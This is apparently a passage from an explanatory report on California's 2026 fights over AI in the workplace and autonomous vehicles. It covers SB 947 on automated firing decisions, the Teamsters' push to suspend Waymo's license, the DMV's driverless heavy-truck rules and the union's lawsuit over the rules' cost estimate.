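Finn made a similar point about AI in general at a union event in downtown San Francisco on the Friday before Labor Day, apparently September 4, 2026. The unions were urging Newsom to sign nine bills on AI. Finn said big technology companies were introducing AI "in a manner that focuses on automation, displacing workers", according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*.

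CBS News also interviewed Michael Bernick, a former head of the state's employment department, who saw little sign of such displacement so far. He said recent data showed no significant overall effect on jobs in California, and advised workers to learn the skills. Statewide totals could hide losses in particular occupations, but Finn's quoted remark includes no figures to compare with Bernick's. Union leaders at the event argued that the state should regulate before jobs are lost.

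### The No Robo Bosses Act

One of the nine bills concerned AI that manages workers. Employers use automated decision systems, often based on AI, to monitor and evaluate staff and sometimes to decide whom to discipline or fire. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, first tried to regulate these decisions in 2025 with SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act.

SB 7 would have required human oversight when an employer used an automated decision system to fire or discipline someone. Employers would also have had to notify workers before using one for employment-related decisions, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Legislature OK’s McNerney’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reported that the bill would also have banned certain uses, such as inferring workers' religion or disciplining them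 for unionizing.

Newsom said he shared McNerney's concern but vetoed the bill. He objected mainly that its restrictions were too broad and that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses using the most innocuous tools, HR Dive reported.

In 2026 McNerney tried to meet those objections with SB 947. The bill focuses on firing and discipline, and his summary of it no longer lists the general advance notice. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the system was the main basis, a human reviewer must make a separate evaluation and gather supporting evidence, according to *The AI bills to watch before California legislators adjourn*, from McNerney's office. The employer must tell the worker, who can ask to see the data behind the decision.

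Workers can't sue under SB 947. The state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. How much the law protects workers will depend on how many cases those officials take on and how independent the human reviews are.

Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, his last day to act on the year's bills. He signed seven of the nine bills that unions had pushed for and vetoed the other two, which dealt with AI in health care. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that labor leaders had told him the bills would affect their support if he ran for president. Newsom cited the lack of federal regulation, according to the Associated Press story *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (ABC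 News, 2026). SB 947's narrower text also removed one of his stated reasons for the 2025 veto, so his signing it doesn't show that political pressure alone changed his mind.

The bill was mainly a project of the labor federation, now called the California Federation of Labor Unions, which also sponsored SB 7. McNerney's office names the federation as the only sponsor of SB 947, but the federation itself lists the Teamsters as a co-sponsor of that bill and of two bills against workplace surveillance (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026). At the San Francisco event, Gonzalez, the federation's president, said that "no non-humans should be able to fire you or discipline you", while Finn's quoted remark was about workers losing their jobs to automation.

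SB 947 does little about that concern. An employer can still replace a worker with software as long as a human makes the decision. A separate law, SB 951, requires employers to tell workers more about layoffs caused by AI and orders a state study of AI's effect on hiring. The federation lists itself as the only sponsor of SB 951. Another new law, AB 2148, goes further for one group. It requires public school employees to be people. Going by the federation's description, it would also protect the West Contra Costa school staff who joined Finn's local in 2017.

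## Robotaxis, driverless truck rules and the 2026 lawsuit

In 2026 Finn's campaign on driverless vehicles shifted from the Legislature to regulators and the courts. In February he and Victor Mineros, the new co-chair of Teamsters California, asked the state to suspend Waymo's robotaxi license. In April the DMV opened California's roads to driverless heavy trucks, and in August the union sued to undo the new rules. By early December, at least two companies had permits to test trucks, and no court ruling had been reported. The governor-elect had promised to reverse the rules.

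### The request to suspend Waymo

In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a large SUV, and the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before contact, according to Petrow-Cohen's Los Angeles Times story, *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban*. That story reported no injury, but ABC7's *CA Teamsters call for suspension of Waymo's operating license after child hit* (2026) reported minor injuries. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation.

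On February 2, Finn and Mineros called on the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies that carry paying passengers, to suspend Waymo's license indefinitely. In their joint statement, Teamsters California's *Teamsters Call for CPUC to Suspend Waymo's Operating License Indefinitely* (2026), the co-chairs also said Waymo's cars illegally ignored school bus stop signs despite a software recall. They linked the accident to what they called Big Tech's goal of replacing "skilled human labor with AI".

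In December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's streets during a power outage. In an interview with the newspaper, Finn asked what would happen in an earthquake, with people trying to evacuate and robotaxis that "can't move at all". This is a stronger argument against robotaxis than the Santa Monica accident, because a whole fleet running the same software can fail at once, while human drivers rarely do. Waymo has since updated its software to better handle traffic signals that have lost power.

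In its account of the accident the week before the union's request, Waymo said a peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison favors the robotaxi, but it apparently assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the robotaxi before the child appeared. A driver who had slowed down more near the school might have done better.

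The commission did not suspend the license. On August 14 its staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California, along with a new vehicle model. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists 29 organizations and individuals that wrote in support of the original request, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Federation of the Blind of California. The only protests came from San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab committee. The Teamsters did not file one, although the deadline was two weeks after they publicly called for a suspension.

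A protest would probably have failed anyway. The staff rejected the San Diego objections about jobs and local control as policy questions for a separate proceeding, and said the DMV was responsible for safe driving on public roads. They did ask Waymo for more information on how it protects riders during major disruptions, which was close to Finn's concern about earthquakes. The Service Employees International Union filed a formal complaint against Waymo at the commission in March. Waymo's *Certificate of Service* shows that the company asked the commission to dismiss it.

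### The DMV's rules for heavy trucks

On April 28 the DMV adopted rules that ended its ban on self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out a staged path for companies that want to run heavy trucks without a driver:

1. Test for 500,000 miles with a safety driver aboard.
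2. Get a second permit and test for another 500,000 miles without a driver.
3. Apply for a permit to deploy the trucks commercially.

Only 100,000 of the test miles in each phase have to be driven in California, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for lawmakers. So a company could do 80% of its testing elsewhere, for example in Texas.

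Companies must also submit a "safety case", a structured explanation of why the vehicle is safe, covering at least 14 areas. The DMV can grant a deployment permit only if the testing convinces it that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's analysis, *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), points out that the rules don't define that term, which leaves the department a lot of discretion.

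Driverless trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household moves. They must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route to places such as warehouses and fuel stations. This road rule is much looser than the 50-mile-per-hour minimum in the DMV's earlier draft.

The DMV presented the rules as good for both safety and the industry. Its director, Steve Gordon, said they added "additional accountability for AV manufacturers". The claim has some basis. The DMV could previously only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also cut a company's fleet or restrict its hours and routes. Police can issue notices to companies for traffic violations by their vehicles. Companies with deployment permits must report crashes to the state, which was one aim of the vetoed AB 3061.

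In a joint statement, Teamsters California co-chairs Finn and Mineros called the rules "reckless", threatened to sue and argued that the Legislature should handle such a sweeping change (Teamsters California, 2026). They also accused the DMV of making policy "behind closed doors".

The charge of secrecy is exaggerated, because the DMV held a workshop and a public hearing, and took written comments in three rounds between April 2025 and February 2026. But the rules went against what the Legislature had wanted in the two vetoed truck bills. The Assembly held its hearing on the rules on June 8, six weeks after they were adopted. The agenda, the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), gave five minutes each to Matt Broad, a Teamsters lobbyist, and Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving truck company Aurora.

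The co-chairs also complained that companies "still won't fully disclose safety data". They had a stronger argument here. The California DMV first proposed that companies submit the evidence behind their safety cases. Aurora objected that the material was highly technical and confidential. The final rules require only a description of the evidence, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, its formal defense of the rules. The department can ask for the evidence itself, but the rules protect trade secrets from public release.

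### The lawsuit

On August 5, Teamsters California sued in Alameda County Superior Court. The defendants include the DMV and the state's Department of Finance. The union wants the judge to set aside the amended rules, bar the DMV from enforcing them and declare that they were a "major regulation", according to Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*.

Under California law, a regulation is major if its economic impact on the state's businesses and individuals exceeds $50 million in a 12-month period. The agency must then prepare a full study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment. The DMV estimated the impact at $5.8 million and did not prepare one.

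The department based its figure on the staff time that companies would need for the new data reports. It assumed that 37 permit holders would each spend 500 hours setting up a reporting system and up to 1,000 hours a year using it, at $105.21 an hour. That comes to about $5.8 million. The estimate covers all self-driving vehicle companies, including those that make only cars, and leaves out anything a trucking company would spend to start operating in California.

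The union's estimate is mostly about that spending. It expects companies to invest in buildings, self-driving trucks, test drivers and service technicians.

| | DMV | Teamsters California |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs counted | Staff time for data reports | Investment by self-driving truck companies |
| Direct costs in the first year | $5.8 million | Almost $288 million |
| Total with indirect costs | No separate estimate | Almost $576 million |
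| Effect on jobs | Unlikely to eliminate any | More than 200,000 could eventually go |
| Full assessment needed | No | Yes |

The case depends on the gap between the DMV's and the union's cost estimates because the $50 million threshold lies between them. The DMV's estimate would stay below the threshold even if multiplied by eight, and the union's estimate of direct costs would stay above it even if divided by five. So the judge may not need a precise figure, but will have to decide which costs count.

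The DMV argues that the wider effects of self-driving trucks depend on technology and business decisions outside its control, and that any long-term estimate would be "highly speculative". It also expects few companies to apply in the first year. The union answers that companies can invest in these trucks only because the DMV lifted the ban.

The union seems to have the better argument about which costs to count. The DMV itself said the rules would open "the California market to AV freight operations", so it is odd to leave out the cost of entering that market. How much companies would spend in the first year is less clear. In mid-August, Kodiak, one of the first two companies with a permit, was running only a handful of trucks. The union wants to stop the industry, but its case also depends on the industry growing fast, because slow growth would support the DMV's estimate.

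The period the DMV used is also open to question. The $50 million test covers any 12-month period up to a year after a regulation is "fully implemented". The DMV defines full implementation as the end of its first 12-month cycle of processing applications, so the test would seem to include the second year, but the DMV considered only the first.

Waymo also told the DMV that the department's estimate was too low, because Waymo expected its own compliance costs to exceed the figure for the whole state. The DMV replied that Waymo had given no details of the workload. Waymo mentioned only millions of dollars over two years, so its objection alone would not bring the total near $50 million.

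The lawsuit would not settle whether driverless trucks are safe, because it challenges how the DMV reached its decision. That includes the union's claim that the department failed to consider the risk to other motorists. A ruling for the DMV would show only that it followed the law on rulemaking. If the union wins, the department could carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, conceded that the procedural complaint "may have merit". But Mark Dalton argued in the institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) that the union wanted the old ban back and had not asked for the missing study. This is only partly fair, because the union asked the court to declare the regulation major, which would require the DMV to do the study before trying again. Finn also called for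 the state to "thoroughly study the consequences" before permitting driverless trucks.

Dalton is right that full repeal is a drastic remedy. It would stop even tests with a safety driver aboard, which the vetoed truck bills would have allowed once the DMV lifted its ban. It could also remove some of the new controls on robotaxis, because the DMV adopted them in the same package, though others would remain in state law. In February, Finn had said that regulators "should have to do more to get a handle on this".

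### How many jobs are at risk

Press reports of the lawsuit gave two different figures for the jobs at stake. TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules* quotes the petition, in which the union's lawyers wrote that self-driving trucks could "eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 semi-truck drivers who work as employees. They added that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of smaller commercial vehicles, between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds, "could also be impacted".

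Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* combined the two groups and reported that around 400,000 people could lose their jobs. The 200,000 figure better reflects the union's claim, because the passage in the petition gives no exact number for the second group and does not predict that all of them would lose their work.

Even that figure is close to a worst case, since it roughly equals the union's own estimate of all commercial truck drivers in California. ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (2026) cites a report projecting that self-driving trucks will have 15% of the US trucking market by 2035. Aurora, which has an interest in fast adoption, commissioned the report. If California lost the same share of its 200,000 jobs, it would lose about 30,000, which is still a large number.

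The DMV's expectation of no job losses and the union's figure of 200,000 also refer to different periods. Few drivers are likely to lose their jobs in the first year, when companies must begin by testing with a safety driver. The union's figure refers to what could happen once the technology spreads, and the DMV declined to estimate that.

### Finn's safety argument and the replies

In Teamsters California's announcement of the union's lawsuit, Finn said that the dangers of robotaxis "scale up exponentially" with trucks that are up to 16 times heavier and travel at highway speeds.

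The difference in potential harm is very large, though "exponentially" is not literally correct. A moving vehicle's energy is proportional to its weight and to the square of its speed, so a truck 16 times as heavy as a robotaxi and going twice as fast has 64 times the energy. Like Finn's 2024 robotaxi comparison, though, this does not show how often driverless trucks would crash.

The available crash figures are of little use for judging driverless trucks, because they cover all self-driving vehicles and Waymo's cars account for much of the driving. According to the Assembly's background paper, companies have reported 218 injury crashes and two deaths involving self-driving vehicles to the federal regulator since 2021. Only seven of the injury crashes were serious.

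Driverless trucks already carry freight in Texas. Aurora has tested there since 2025, and in the week the DMV adopted its rules, Bot Auto completed a 230-mile delivery from Houston to Dallas with nobody in the cab. These trips show that trucks can deliver freight without a driver under some conditions, but there have been too few to compare their fatal crash rate with that of human drivers.

The same problem limits the DMV's mileage requirement. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a truck that matched them would have about a 1% chance of one in a million miles of testing. A company could meet the requirement without a death even if its trucks were several times as dangerous as those with human drivers. The testing should reveal more common failures, such as hard braking or stopping in traffic, but the DMV will have to rely heavily on the companies' safety cases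 to assess the risk of the rarest and worst crashes.

Hoodline (2025) quoted Daniel Goff, an industry executive, as saying that bringing driverless trucks to California's freeways would "enhance road safety and grow the economy". Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, called the rules "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Aurora said it looked forward to working with California lawmakers on safe deployment.

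William Hall, owner of the Port of Oakland trucking company Coyote Container, supported the rules. He told ABC7 that the biggest problems for trucking companies were finding drivers, keeping them and keeping them out of accidents. Hall also expected the technology to provide more jobs. But if employers want the technology because it lets them use fewer drivers, any new jobs would have to be in other kinds of work. Scott Moura, acting head of UC Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies, saw a benefit in trucks that can run around the clock, but noted that the jobs at risk are often skilled and well paid.

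Dalton accused the Teamsters of using safety to "conceal a labor protection argument". Finn's quoted remarks on the lawsuit focus on safety, but he and Mineros had openly raised the threat to jobs in February and April, and the union called self-driving trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods when it announced the lawsuit. Dalton also pointed out that the early Teamsters adapted when motor vehicles replaced horses, retraining drivers and taking in new members. The comparison is limited because a motor truck still needed a driver.

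### The first permits and a new governor

The lawsuit did not stop the DMV from issuing permits. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak had the first two permits for heavy trucks within days of the filing. Kodiak was already testing, mostly around its office in Mountain View. Both companies must keep a safety driver behind the wheel, so for now their trucks meet the main requirement of the vetoed bills.

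No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, but California had elected a new governor. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, won the November 3 election with nearly 60% of the vote in early returns (Bradley and Fortin-Caldera, 2026, *Xavier Becerra elected as California’s next governor, AP projects*). The Teamsters had first backed Katie Porter.

The union says Becerra committed to reversing the heavy-truck rules if elected. In a less specific post in March, Becerra wrote that "trucks still need drivers" and that driverless trucks must take second place to jobs and safety. Engadget reported that he took this position after pressure from organized labor.

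Becerra takes office in January 2027, and reversing the rules could take time. The DMV took 20 months to go from its first draft to the final version, and a repeal would normally require another round of public comment. If the union is right that the rules were a major regulation, repealing them might also require a full assessment. Becerra could act sooner by settling the lawsuit, or could sign an operator bill if the Legislature passed one again. The DMV could also use its discretion to withhold driverless permits while the rules remain in force.
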